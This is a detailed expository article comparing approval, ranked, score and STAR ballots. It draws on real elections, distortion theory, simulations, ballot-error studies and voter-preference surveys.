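According to FairVote, 30% of respondents in the mayoral poll said they had voted strategically. On the same page, it also reports that in a poll of people who voted in 2020, nearly a third of those who chose one candidate did so strategically. Neither figure suggests that most single-candidate voters thought they were voting tactically. Only 51% of respondents in the mayoral poll could correctly identify approval voting, so some may have marked one candidate out of habit.

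Fargo won't provide much more evidence, because North Dakota banned approval voting in 2025 and ended the city's use of it.

### St. Louis

Marking a second candidate is less risky in St. Louis than in Fargo because St. Louis holds a runoff between the top two, so a voter's favourite can finish behind the other candidate they marked and still advance. FairVote therefore considers St. Louis's 2021 average of 1.6 approvals per voter low. Numbers from elections with one winner and from primaries that choose two finalists are therefore not directly comparable. Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string*, studied approval elections with several winners and voters who know how everyone else will vote. His results give some support to limiting approvals to the number of seats, though he concludes that the argument for this limit fails once all voters respond to one another.

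Approvals per voter fell from 1.56 in 2021 to about 1.4 in 2025, as would be expected if voters had learned to withhold second approvals. But the candidates and the political situation had also changed, so two elections can't establish a trend. The city-wide average also hides differences between neighbourhoods in how many candidates voters approved.

Shentrup, commenting on Durning's article, argues that approval voting hasn't necessarily failed when many voters approve only one candidate. His example is a 2021 council primary in St. Louis in which Michelle Sherod received 1,195 approvals (69.04%), Tina Pihl 800 (46.22%) and Don De Vivo 106 (6.12%). He calls Sherod "to a statistical near-certainty, the most popular candidate". FairVote reports that Pihl, who finished second in the primary, won the runoff, and that the runoffs reversed the order of the top two in three council races.

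Judging by the primary totals, Shentrup was probably right about the people who voted in the primary. The percentages imply about 1,731 voters, of whom about 370 marked two candidates if everyone marked one or two. Even if all 370 had marked Sherod and Pihl and preferred Pihl, the other 825 Sherod voters would still have outnumbered Pihl's 800. Pihl would have needed support from people who marked only De Vivo to have a majority over Sherod. Turnout was 30% higher in the general election, and some primary voters may have changed their minds, so the reversal doesn't show that the approval totals misrepresented primary voters.

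### The French experiment of 2002

The economists Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten tried approval voting alongside the first round of the 2002 French presidential election. About 2,600 voters in Orsay and Gy-les-Nonains filled in an experimental ballot after casting their official votes. They approved an average of 3.15 of the 16 candidates, and about 11% approved just one.

These voters had more candidates to choose from than voters in Fargo or St. Louis, and approving a second candidate couldn't make their favourite lose the real election. The result suggests that many people are willing to approve several candidates, but it can't show how many would still do so if the ballots decided who became president.

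## How much the missing information changes who wins

A ballot that doesn't record strength of preference may still elect the right candidate most of the time. Researchers have tried to find out how often it elects the wrong one by proving how badly a voting method can go wrong, by simulating elections, and by running surveys in which the same people fill in several kinds of ballot. The proofs cover every possible electorate, including some that will never occur. Simulations give averages that depend on the assumptions made about voters, and the surveys use real voters in hypothetical elections.

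### The worst case for a ranked ballot

In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure called distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey of the work that followed, define it for a voting rule as the largest possible value, over all electorates, of:

(total utility of the best candidate) / (total utility of the candidate the rule elects)

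A rule with a distortion of 1 always elects the candidate with the highest total.

In the 51–49 election, A, B and C have totals of 510, 900 and 490 when B is a good compromise, and 510, 100 and 490 when B is a poor one. The rankings are identical, so a ranked rule must elect the same candidate both times. If A wins, the ratio of the highest total to the winner's total is 900/510, or about 1.8, in the first case and 1 in the second. If B wins, the ratio is 1 in the first case and 510/100, or 5.1, in the second. A ranked rule therefore has a lower worst-case ratio if it elects A, whereas approval voting can elect the candidate with the highest total in both cases.

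Finding the worst case requires a common scale, so theorists usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. The same 51–49 rankings then allow a worse result. Suppose A's 51 supporters hardly care who wins and value each candidate at about 1/3, while C's 49 supporters value C at 1 and the others at 0. A's total is about 17 and C's is about 66, so electing A gives a ratio of about 3.9.

With more candidates, the ratio can be much larger. Single-choice voting with m candidates has a distortion of at most m². The winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and a favourite is worth at least 1/m to each of them, so with n voters the winner's total is at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors proved that no rule using rankings can guarantee a distortion below the order of m² unless it picks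 winners partly by lottery.

A version of their example has 800 voters and ten candidates. Eight candidates have 100 first choices each, X is second on half the ballots, and Y is second on the other half. Suppose the rule elects W, one of the eight, whose supporters all rank Y second. Those supporters may value every candidate at 0.1, while nobody else values W at all, which gives W a total of 10. If the 400 voters who rank X second like X as much as their favourite, X's total is 210, which is 21 times W's. Electing X or Y instead is no safer, because voters may care only about their first choices.

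Judged by distortion, single-choice voting, which few theorists would recommend, does better than the Borda count and every method that always elects a Condorcet winner. Suppose 50 voters prefer A to B to C, 50 prefer C to B to A, and one prefers B to A to C. B beats each rival head to head by 51 to 50 and wins the Borda count with 102 points to A's 101. But B may be worthless to the first 100 voters and worth only 1/3 to the last, in which case A's total is 151 times B's. The ratio grows with the electorate if the pattern stays the same, so the Borda count and every Condorcet method have unlimited distortion.

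### What a cutoff can guarantee

Approval ballots give a better guarantee than rankings in this model if voters use a suitable cutoff. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so their average over the m candidates is 1/m. Suppose each of the n voters approves every candidate at or above that average, and the winner gets k approvals. The winner's total utility is then at least k/m. Every voter approves somebody, so k is at least n/m. A rival gets at most 1 from each of at most k approvers, and less than 1/m from each of the other voters. Those other voters add at most n/m, which is no more than k, so the rival's total is at most 2k. This is at most 2m times the winner's total, compared with a ratio on the order of m² for rankings.

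This advantage is smaller when there are few candidates. With ten candidates, approval voting's ratio is at most 20, while the ranked example above reached 21. With twenty, the corresponding figures are 40 and 91.

Adding cutoffs quickly reduces distortion. Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, study ballots on which voters sort m candidates using t cutoffs set by officials. They give a rule with a distortion of at most 2(2m)^(1/t), and show that for a single winner, no rule without a lottery can improve on the order of m^(1/t). With ten candidates, the limit is 8.9 for two cutoffs and 3.6 for five.

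Five cutoffs create six levels, as on a scale of 0 to 5, but the levels are very unevenly spaced. With ten candidates, the cutoffs are about 0.55, 0.30, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.05. The guarantee also requires voters to measure their utilities against these cutoffs and report honestly. On a real approval ballot, voters choose their own cutoffs, and someone who approves nearly every candidate can help elect one who is worth almost nothing to them.

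A ballot can work well without collecting every detail of voters' preferences. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues study how low the distortion can be for a given number of bits from each voter. They propose that voters name their few best candidates and give each a rough score. With m candidates, naming one favourite and choosing between two levels for it takes one bit more than an ordinary vote, and lowers the distortion from the order of m² to the order of m√m. Rough scores for every candidate keep the distortion below a fixed number however many candidates run, and in large fields they need fewer bits than a full ranking. Mandal, Shah and Woodruff later proved in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* that when every voter answers the same fixed question, a distortion of d requires about m/d bits per voter, ignoring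 logarithmic factors.

By this measure, a ranking uses its bits inefficiently, because it records the order of candidates the voter considers worthless in as much detail as the order of the leading ones. Anshelevich and colleagues also report work by Georgios Amanatidis and co-authors in which each voter submits a ranking and then answers one well-chosen question about their exact utility for a candidate. Adding that answer reduces the distortion from the order of m² to the order of m.

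In *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah let voters put a "much more" sign between two neighbouring candidates in a ranking if they value the lower one at no more than a set fraction of the higher one. If that fraction is one half, the 51–49 electorates no longer cast identical ballots. A's supporters put the sign only between B and C when B is a good compromise, but also put it between A and B when B is a poor one.

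If the sign is optional, the worst case is an election in which nobody uses it, so the guarantee is no better than for plain rankings. Even if voters must mark every such gap, the distortion grows at least in proportion to m. Kahng and colleagues get a better guarantee by assuming that every voter has a large gap between their first and second choices. Single-choice voting is then as good as any rule without a lottery, up to a constant factor, because each voter's favourite matters most.

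### Voters as points on a map

The alarming numbers depend heavily on allowing voters to have almost any utilities. Many theorists instead place voters and candidates on a map of opinions and measure each voter's dissatisfaction by their distance from the winner. This rules out many strange electorates, since nobody can be close to two candidates who are far apart.

Suppose A and B are two miles apart. Fifty voters stand midway between them and very slightly prefer A, and another 50 stand where B is. The rankings are split evenly, so a ranked rule might elect A, whose total distance from the voters is 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150 miles. B's total is 50 miles. Without a lottery, no ranked rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 between the winner's total and the lowest total, and in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis and co-authors found a rule that achieves 3 for any number of candidates.

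The table gives the worst-case ratios for several kinds of information in this model.

| What the rule knows | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Rankings, under the best rule | 3 |
| Rankings, under Copeland's rule (most pairwise wins) | 5 |
| Rankings, under IRV | Grows slowly with the number of candidates |
| Approvals, with any cutoffs | Unlimited |
| Approvals, with cutoffs based on an accurate poll of first choices | About 4.24 |
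| How many times farther each voter is from one candidate than from another | 2, or about 1.41 with two candidates |

The last row comes from *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019). Even that much detail about strength of preference only improves the guarantee from 3 to 2. Partial detail may improve it less. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, voters must mark each neighbouring pair in their ranking where the nearer candidate's distance is at most a set fraction of the other's. With ten candidates and a fraction of one half, the ratio can still reach about 2.9, and it stays at 3 if marking is optional. The gain is larger if the first big gap in voters' rankings comes near the top.

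Approval voting is the least predictable method in this model. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, show that there is always some set of honest approvals that elects the best candidate, but another honest set may elect a terrible one. If all voters approve candidates within the same distance, the ratio depends on how many of them approve the best candidate. It is at most 3 when between a quarter and half of voters do, but can reach 9 when only 10% do and 11 when 90% do. *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals* (2023) studies better ways to use these approvals, and a rule can get the ratio below 3 with them if it knows how far apart the candidates are.

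Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, propose a way for voters to decide whom to approve. A poll first reports each candidate's share of first choices. Voters then go down their own rankings, approving candidates until those approved have a set share of the first choices between them. Setting that share at about 38% gives the best guarantee, a ratio of 4.24, while setting it at 50% gives a ratio of 5.

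In the room-temperature example, no option has 38% of first choices, so every voter approves two, and Warm wins with approval from all 1,000. In Alaska's 2022 special election, the winner depends on the target. With a target of 38%, Peltola's supporters would approve only her, because she had about 40% of first choices. Assuming nobody approved a candidate they hadn't ranked, she would beat Begich by 94,918 approvals to 87,859. With a target of 50%, most of her supporters would also approve Begich, and he would win with 135,266.

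This instruction removes strength of preference from the approval ballot. Voters use their rankings and the poll to decide whom to approve, so the two 51–49 electorates would cast identical approval ballots and elect A both times. Frank and Peters also assume that everyone follows the instruction, which tactical voters might not do. Small errors in the poll do only limited harm to the guarantee.

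In all these ratios, the best candidate is the one with the lowest total distance. Pierczyński and Skowron also try a standard under which the best candidate is the one acceptable to the most voters. By definition, approval voting always elects that candidate if voters approve exactly the candidates they find acceptable. IRV has a worse limit than single-choice voting under this standard.

### When voters make mistakes

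Theorists usually assume that voters rank candidates without error. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, drop this assumption, and their verdict on the ranked methods is almost the reverse of the earlier one. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a voter ranks X above Z is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(X) − u(Z))))

A voter who sees little difference between two candidates orders them almost at random, while one who sees a large difference rarely gets the order wrong. A higher β means fewer mistakes.

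This example uses the 51–49 election with a large electorate, utilities divided by 10, and β set at 5. When B is a good compromise, A's supporters put A above B only 62% of the time, but C's supporters put B above A 99% of the time. B therefore beats A by about 68% to 32%, and beats C too. When B is a poor compromise, A beats B by about 69% to 31% and C by 51% to 49%. A Condorcet count now elects the candidate with the higher total utility in both cases, using only rankings, because voters' mistakes make the result reflect strength of preference, as scattered cutoffs do in approval voting.

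Alipour and Goyal prove that, in very large electorates with β at 5, the Borda count and Copeland's rule have a distortion of at most about 5.1, however many candidates there are. Single-choice voting can reach almost 49 with 100 candidates. But rankings reveal strength of preference only if voters are more likely to misorder two candidates when their preference between them is weak. With β at 50, A's supporters almost always rank A above B, and A wins even when B is a good compromise.

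### Average results in simulated elections

Few elections resemble the worst case, so other researchers generate thousands of random electorates and average the results. Warren Smith's simulations use Bayesian regret, which is the average difference between the best candidate's utility and the winner's. Smith found the lowest regret under score voting. Jameson Quinn, a statistician, uses voter satisfaction efficiency, which puts the same comparison on a scale where 100% means always electing the best candidate and 0% means choosing at random:

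(winner's average − random candidate's average) / (best candidate's average − random candidate's average)

If the two 51–49 electorates are equally common, a rule that always elects A yields an average total of 510. A random candidate averages 500 and the best candidate averages 705, so the rule's efficiency is only 10/205, or about 5%. If B is always a poor compromise, electing A is 100% efficient. The mix of electorates can therefore affect efficiency more than the type of ballot does.

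One case simple enough to work out by hand has three candidates and a very large electorate, with every order of preference equally likely. Each voter's favourite is worth 1 to them, their last choice is worth 0, and their second choice is equally likely to be worth anything in between. Everybody votes honestly, approval voters mark each candidate worth more to them than the average of the three, and rating ballots allow any number from 0 to 1.

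For a method that adds up points, the efficiency equals the correlation between points and utilities, with both measured from each voter's own average. Under approval voting, the products of points and utilities add up to 7/12 per voter on average, the squared utilities to 5/9, and the squared points to 2/3. The efficiency is therefore (7/12) / √(5/9 × 2/3), or about 96%. STAR and IRV need a longer calculation because they have more than one stage.

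| Method | Efficiency with honest voters |
|---|---|
| Score voting | 100% |
| Approval voting | 96% |
| Borda count | 95% |
| STAR voting | 92% |
| IRV | 89% |
| Single-choice voting | 82% |

Score voting gets a perfect result by definition, because its totals are also the standard for judging the winner. Approval ballots and rankings counted with the Borda count both lose little, and about the same amount. IRV uses the same rankings but does worse than the Borda count, so more than half of its shortfall comes from how the ballots are counted. STAR does worse than approval voting despite its more detailed ballot, because its runoff sometimes elects a candidate who didn't have the highest total.

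If some voters have more at stake than others, even honest scores don't show that difference once they are stretched to fill the scale. When each voter's utility for each candidate is drawn separately between 0 and 1, score voting falls to 91%, approval voting to 87.5% and IRV to 81%.

Tactical voting makes the comparison depend on further guesses. One example uses the first set of utilities and assumes everyone believes that two of the three candidates, chosen at random, are the only serious contenders. Tactical approval and score voters mark the contender they prefer, plus the third candidate if they value that candidate more than the average of the two contenders. Both methods then have an efficiency of 88%. Single-choice voting falls to 60% because the third candidate gets no votes.

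IRV could score higher or lower than approval voting, depending on how voters are assumed to rank the candidates. If every voter ranks their preferred contender first, IRV also falls to 60%. If voters see little reason to do that and rank honestly, it stays at 89%. Supporters of either system can therefore choose the assumption that favors it. James Green-Armytage found that approval voting is open to manipulation more often than IRV, which supports honest ranking as the more natural assumption, though IRV can still sometimes be manipulated.

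The results also depend on how voters' opinions are distributed. In Quinn's simulations, which group voters into clusters with similar views, STAR does better than approval voting, the reverse of their order in the table. Sara Wolk, Quinn and Marcus Ogren used voter satisfaction efficiency in a 2023 article arguing for STAR.

### The American election of 2016

Surveying real voters avoids some of these guesses. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of Americans taken in the last days before the 2016 presidential election. The Center for Election Science designed the survey, and Hamlin co-wrote the paper. The 2,347 usable responses came from a panel chosen to represent the country's adults.

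Participants voted under single-choice voting, approval voting, score voting on a scale of 0 to 5, and IRV with up to three rankings. They also rated, on the same scale, how much they wanted each candidate to win, whatever that candidate's chances. About half saw the four main nominees, and the rest saw nine candidates, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who had lost their parties' primaries.

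Hillary Clinton won under every method with four candidates. With nine, the methods disagreed:

| Ballot | Clinton | Sanders | Trump | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 31.4% | 20.0% | 27.8% | Clinton |
| IRV, last three candidates | 33% | 28% | 39% | Clinton, by 54% to 46% over Trump |
| Approval | 39.8% | 39.3% | 33.7% | Too close to call |
| Score, average | 2.32 | 2.72 | 2.00 | Sanders |
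| Honest rating, average | 2.11 | 2.35 | 1.77 | Sanders |

Clinton's lead in approvals was so small that she won in only 60% of random resamples of the data. About half the participants who saw nine candidates approved just one, but those who approved more lifted Sanders from a distant third to a near tie.

Igersheim and colleagues consider Sanders the best candidate on the voters' own ratings and conclude that score voting, and possibly approval voting, would have served Americans better. Their data are weaker evidence that strength of preference decided who won. On the honest ratings, 54% of those with a preference between Sanders and Clinton preferred Sanders, and he also beat every other candidate head to head, so a Condorcet count would elect him using only the order of the ratings. IRV would have elected Clinton from the same ratings, because it would have eliminated Sanders before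 he could face her alone.

On the ranked ballots people actually submitted, however, 51% put Clinton above Sanders, so a Condorcet count would have elected her too. The gap is small for a sample of 1,188, and participants could rank only three of the nine candidates. On the score ballots, Sanders again beat everyone head to head and had the highest average, so STAR would have elected him.

Sanders's lead over Clinton doesn't depend much on the size of the steps between ratings. For each rating from 1 to 4, more voters gave at least that rating to Sanders than to Clinton, but more voters gave Clinton a 5. Only a scale that put nearly all its weight on the highest rating would have favoured her.

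Score voting escapes Arrow's theorem only if voters score candidates by fixed standards, and the two lists of candidates also help test whether they do. Scores changed much less than approvals when rivals joined. Clinton's average score was 2.33 with four candidates and 2.32 with nine, while her approval fell from 50% to 40%. This was a fairly easy test, however, because most voters already had someone to love or hate on the shorter list.

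These results don't show that Sanders would have become president. He hadn't faced months of Republican attacks as the nominee, and participants had nothing to lose by scoring him generously. Igersheim and colleagues add that parties and candidates would have campaigned differently under another voting rule.

### Winners in the French experiments

Igersheim and colleagues found that, compared with single-choice voting, approval and rating ballots help "inclusive" candidates, whom many voters like moderately, and hurt "exclusive" ones, whom some voters love and many reject. Earlier French experiments showed the same pattern.

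Adding the missing information doesn't always change the winner. François Hollande narrowly beat François Bayrou under majority judgment in Laraki's 2012 poll, and he also won the real election. Bayrou, a typical inclusive candidate, finished fifth in the official first round, with about 9% of the vote. The extra information greatly improved his standing, but whether he would have won under approval voting depended on how good voters had to consider a candidate before approving of him.

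In Delemazure's tests on rankings from online participants in 2022, changing only the counting method changed the winner, usually from Emmanuel Macron under IRV to Yannick Jadot under the Borda count. Jadot received less than 5% of the official first-round vote, so these participants are a poor guide to whom France would have elected under the Borda count.

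## What richer ballots cost, and which ballots voters prefer

A ballot with more options takes longer to fill in and gives voters more ways to make mistakes. If it confuses enough people, the extra information may not be worth collecting. Researchers have studied this by counting mistakes, timing voters and asking people which ballots they like.

### Mistakes on three kinds of ballot

*The Impact of Input Rules and Ballot Options on Voting Error* (Maloy and Ward, 2021) reports an online experiment run in the ten days before the Super Tuesday primaries of March 2020. The 6,290 respondents, who lived in Colorado, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia, voted in a hypothetical presidential race between real politicians from different parties. Each respondent was randomly assigned a single-choice, ranked or grading ballot and a list of either six or eight candidates. On the grading ballot, an A was worth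 4 points and an F 0. The software let people break the instructions, as a paper ballot does.

A voter who marks two names on a single-choice ballot loses the whole vote. Mistakes on the other ballots usually do less damage. Someone who ranks Mike Bloomberg first and both Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren second breaks the rules, but the ballot still counts for Bloomberg. If the voter instead ranks Bloomberg and Warren equal first, officials can't tell whom to count it for. Maloy and Ward therefore separated mismarked ballots, which contain at least one mistake, from void ballots, which can't count for anybody.

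Their regression results imply the following odds, compared with the single-choice ballot:

| | Ranked ballot | Grading ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a mismarked ballot | 2.4 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| Odds of a void ballot | 0.89 times as high | 0.78 times as high |

Both increases in mismarking are statistically significant. The difference in void ballots is not significant for ranking and only borderline for grading, so the richer ballots seem to have led to more mistakes but not more lost votes. The figure for grading may slightly overstate lost votes, because Maloy and Ward counted a ballot as void if it gave every candidate the same grade, which could be a deliberate abstention.

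The longer list of candidates also led to more mistakes, especially on the ranked ballot. With eight candidates, the predicted rate of mismarking was 11.15 percentage points higher on the ranked ballot than on the single-choice ballot, a much bigger gap than with six. Part of that gap probably arose because the ranked ballot had only six rankings for eight candidates. Maloy and Ward suspect that some people gave several disliked candidates the sixth ranking because there was nowhere else to put them.

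### Why extra marks can't spoil an approval ballot

The experiment didn't include an approval ballot, but voters can't overvote on one. An overvote is a ballot with more marks than the rules allow, and approval voting sets no limit. With eight candidates and one box for each, there are 256 ways to fill in the boxes. Officials can count all 256 under approval voting, but under single-choice rules only eight are valid votes, one is blank and the other 247 are void as overvotes.

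The protection disappears if the rules cap the number of approvals, as they do in many cities when residents vote on local projects. It also doesn't help with illegible marks.

A valid ballot doesn't prove that the voter understood it. An approval ballot looks normal even if the voter thought only one mark was allowed or marked the candidates they wanted to reject, whereas a ranked ballot with two first choices is visibly a mistake. Researchers call valid votes that contradict the voter's intentions "wrong" votes, and Maloy and Ward didn't try to measure them. There may have been quite a few in Fargo, where barely half the respondents in FairVote's poll could identify approval voting.

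### Ranked ballots in real elections

The political scientists Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley examined ranked ballots from Alaska, Maine, New York and San Francisco. They classed 4.8% of nearly three million ballots as improperly marked, according to *Shaky political science*, a DemocracySOS article critical of their study. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Study* reports that they found rejection rates of 0.35% in the first round of counting and 0.53% by the last. The final rate is about one rejected ballot for every nine improperly marked.

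Those proportions fit Maloy and Ward's experiment, where most mistakes on ranked ballots were also harmless. They are higher than the rate in Bartola's FairVote article, *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows*, which puts void ranked ballots at "about 0.02%, or about two in a thousand". Two in a thousand is 0.2%, so the percentage is ten times too low.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* criticizes Pettigrew and Radley for giving too little context. It says that officials count most ballots with mistakes as the voter intended, and that with ranked voting an average of 17% more votes directly affect the contest between the top candidates. This is a strong argument for ranked ballots over single-choice ones, because the gain is far larger than the share of ballots rejected.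 It is a weaker argument for ranked ballots over approval ballots, which also let people support both a minor candidate and one of the leaders, without the risk of an overvote.

Comparisons before and after a change of ballot give mixed results. Maloy and Ward report that rejected votes in Scottish council elections rose from 0.8% to 1.8% when Scotland adopted ranked ballots in 2007, but it also began electing several councillors per district that year. In Maine's two congressional districts, the share of blank or invalid votes fell from 3.6% and 3.5% in 2016 to 2.3% and 2.1% in 2018, after the state adopted ranked ballots. But 2016 was a presidential year, when more people vote for president and leave the other contests blank, so the ranked ballot probably didn't cause the drop. There was little change in Minneapolis.

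*The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) points out that the number of rejected ballots also depends on local rules. Suppose a voter ranks A first, leaves the second and third rankings blank, and ranks B fourth. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) explains that Alameda County, California, ignores the blanks and treats B as the second choice. Alaska disregards every candidate listed after two consecutive blanks. If A is eliminated, the ballot passes to B in Alameda County but stops counting in Alaska. *Counting by the Book* (2026) quotes the Alaskan law, which also makes a ballot inactive when its highest ranking still in play contains an overvote. Most Australian elections are stricter still and count a ballot only if it ranks every candidate.

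Voters seem to make fewer errors with practice. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) finds that the share of void ballots fell substantially between New York City's first ranked mayoral primary, in 2021, and its second, in 2025. *Ballot usage analysis and design recommendations for RCV elections* (Otis 2022), a report by FairVote and the Ranked Choice Voting Resource Center, similarly links errors to a change in ballot style. It also finds that people make more mistakes when they have to connect an arrow than when they fill in an oval, a difference unrelated to how much the ballot lets them express.

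### How long people take, and what they find hard

The best evidence on effort comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. These votes are a demanding test because the lists of projects can be very long. Warsaw's had 138 in 2023, according to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023).

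Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person voted once on a list of 10 or 20 projects, using one of six kinds of ballot:

- approving up to a fixed number of projects
- approving projects that fit within the budget
- approving every project worth at least a set number of points to the voter
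- ranking all the projects
- ranking them by value for money
- dividing 100 points among them

People who approved up to a fixed number of projects finished fastest. They also gave their ballot the highest ratings for ease and for how well it captured their preferences, although it recorded less than a full ranking. Ranking by value for money took longest. Dividing points was also slow, and people who did it were the least likely to pass a memory test on how they had just voted. People who ranked the projects did best on that test.

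Dividing 100 points is partly an arithmetic problem, because every point for one project has to come from another, a constraint that scores from 0 to 5 don't have. Fairstein and colleagues take the results for points as a sign that asking voters for numerical utilities is "generally not feasible", but that goes too far for rating ballots.

In an earlier, unpublished experiment, Benadè and co-authors asked 1,200 people to choose items to take to a desert island. They also found that approving a limited number of options took little mental effort, though participants didn't always think so.

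A Swiss experiment produced a very different result for approval ballots. For *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) had 180 students in Zurich vote on the same 24 projects six times, with a different ballot each time. The students approved any number of projects, chose exactly five, ranked five, divided five points among the projects, divided ten points among the projects, and divided ten points among the five they had ranked. They earned up to 20 Swiss francs extra, depending on how much of the budget went to projects they supported.

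Participants rated unlimited approval the easiest ballot, at 3.25 on a five-point scale, and dividing five points the hardest, at 1.71. But when asked which ballot a city should use, they put unlimited approval last. Ranking five projects and dividing ten points among five received the highest scores, which were similar. In a regression, a ballot's rating for expressiveness strongly predicted whether people recommended it, with a coefficient of 0.89. The coefficient for ease was 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

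The participants' comments partly explain this. Of the reasons they gave for putting unlimited approval last, 105 were about being unable to set priorities clearly and 38 were about feeling overwhelmed. On average, participants had approved 10.6 of the 24 projects, with no way to show which few they cared about most. Critics make the same complaint about approval voting in elections, and here it came from people who had just used the ballot.

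The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Fairstein and colleagues tested approval with a cap, which makes people choose their priorities, whereas the least popular Swiss ballot had no cap. The American participants also saw only one ballot each, so they couldn't compare ballots. Yang and colleagues let everyone compare all six, but always in the same order, and their participants were university students with time to spare. Neither experiment had people rate candidates one by one, as they would under score or STAR voting.

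The extra effort didn't change the Swiss totals much. Five of the six ballots, including the one on which people chose five projects, gave each project a similar share of the vote. Only unlimited approval differed, spreading support more evenly. A short list of approvals therefore captured most of what the rankings and points did, at least once Yang and colleagues added up 180 ballots.

People seem willing to spend some extra time when the vote is real. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) uses data from an online platform that has hosted more than 150 participatory budgeting votes. Voters typically spent longer on ballots with more projects or more choices to make, but they were no more likely to quit before finishing. The data can't show how many people were put off before they started.

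### Who uses the extra options

Political scientist David Kimball found that voters in St. Louis's majority-white wards approved more candidates than voters in its majority-Black wards. If some people use an approval ballot more fully than others, they might have more influence.

The difference in influence is smaller than the number of marks suggests, since a ballot that approves three of four candidates affects no more pairings than a ballot that approves one. Voters who mark one name may do so by choice rather than out of confusion. MCI Maps' *"Approval Voting" in the St. Louis Mayoral Election* suggests that many voters in the city's northern wards may have wanted to support only Tishaura Jones. It also reports that approval voting was less popular in Black neighbourhoods. The reform passed with 68% of the vote, but many heavily Black wards narrowly opposed it.

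Piel's article for the Center for Election Science, *Would JD Vance Have won an Approval Voting Primary?*, reports similar differences in a poll on Ohio's 2022 Republican Senate primary. White and Asian respondents approved more candidates than Black and Hispanic respondents did. Respondents with a bachelor's degree approved 1.96 candidates on average, compared with 1.74 for those with no more than a high school education. The racial comparison is shaky because every Asian respondent approved the same candidate, so there were probably only a handful of them.

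With ranked ballots, the clearest gaps between groups of voters are in mistakes. New York's 2021 primary had more void ballots in districts with lower incomes and less education, and the link with education persisted more weakly in 2025. Maloy and Ward cite studies that found higher rates of blank or invalid votes in San Francisco precincts with more Latino, elderly or less educated residents, and persistent racial gaps in Minneapolis. These gaps are more serious than differences in how many candidates voters approve, because a voter whose ballot is void has no influence on the result.

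It is much less clear that ranking causes these gaps. Single-choice elections also tend to have more blank and invalid votes in precincts with more Black residents or fewer high school graduates, and some of those blank votes are deliberate. Precinct figures also can't show which individuals made the mistakes. According to Bartola, the Super Tuesday experiment found smaller racial and gender gaps in void votes with ranked ballots than with single-choice ones. Maloy and Ward's published regressions can't confirm this, because they estimate the effect of race across both ballots together. In those estimates, Black respondents were more likely to mismark a ballot but not significantly more likely to cast a void one.

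### Most Americans chose the ballot they knew

The Swiss students liked expressive ballots, but American voters in two surveys mostly preferred the least expressive one, the single-choice ballot. André Blais, Carolina Plescia and Semra Sevi describe both surveys in *Choosing to "Vote As Usual"*, a brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group. One survey used six real candidates in states holding Democratic primaries on Super Tuesday in 2020. The other was national and used fictional candidates. Each respondent voted four times, in random order, using single-choice, approval, ranked and 0-to-5 rating ballots.

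After each vote, respondents rated their satisfaction with the ballot from 0 to 10. Blais and colleagues then rescaled each person's four ratings to add up to 10, so a ballot that people liked no more or less than the others would average 2.5.

| | Real candidates | Fictional candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 3.36 | 3.08 |
| Approval, ranking and rating, on average | 2.22 | 2.31 |
| Share who liked single choice best | Over 60% | Over 60% |

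Approval, ranking and rating ballots all scored about the same in the surveys. If voters badly missed being able to show strength of preference, the rating ballot should have scored higher than the approval ballot. The surveys also don't support the idea that approval ballots are especially frustrating compared with rankings.

The preference for single choice was weaker than the 60% suggests. Nearly half the respondents had given their highest satisfaction rating to two or more ballots, usually including the single-choice one. When they had to pick a favourite, most of them chose single choice, the ballot they already knew.

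Blais and colleagues think this was a bias towards the status quo rather than a taste for simplicity. Less educated respondents were no keener on the single-choice ballot than others, whereas older respondents much preferred it. People who had used ranked ballots also rated them more highly, though places that adopt ranked ballots may already have had more people who liked them. Status quo bias is still a plausible explanation, and it would also help explain the Swiss result. Only 16 of the 180 students had heard of participatory budgeting, so hardly any had a usual way of voting in it, and they were not offered a single-choice ballot.

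### Why the Python developers gave up approval ballots

The Python core developers began electing their Steering Council by approval voting in 2019, with a limit of five approvals. Late that year they removed the limit in a poll of 33 people, with one vote against, according to *How to enact changes to PEP 13*, a discussion on the Python forum.

In late 2024 they replaced approval voting with STAR. The main argument in *Adopting STAR voting*, another forum discussion, was that giving each candidate up to five stars would let voters "express their preference among acceptable candidates". One participant was "only lukewarm" about the chosen version, which fills the seats one at a time by repeating the STAR count, and saw little advantage in it over approval voting. That participant preferred a proportional version, which would have given smaller groups a better chance of a seat. The developer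 who proposed the change chose the repeated count because it was easier to explain to voters.

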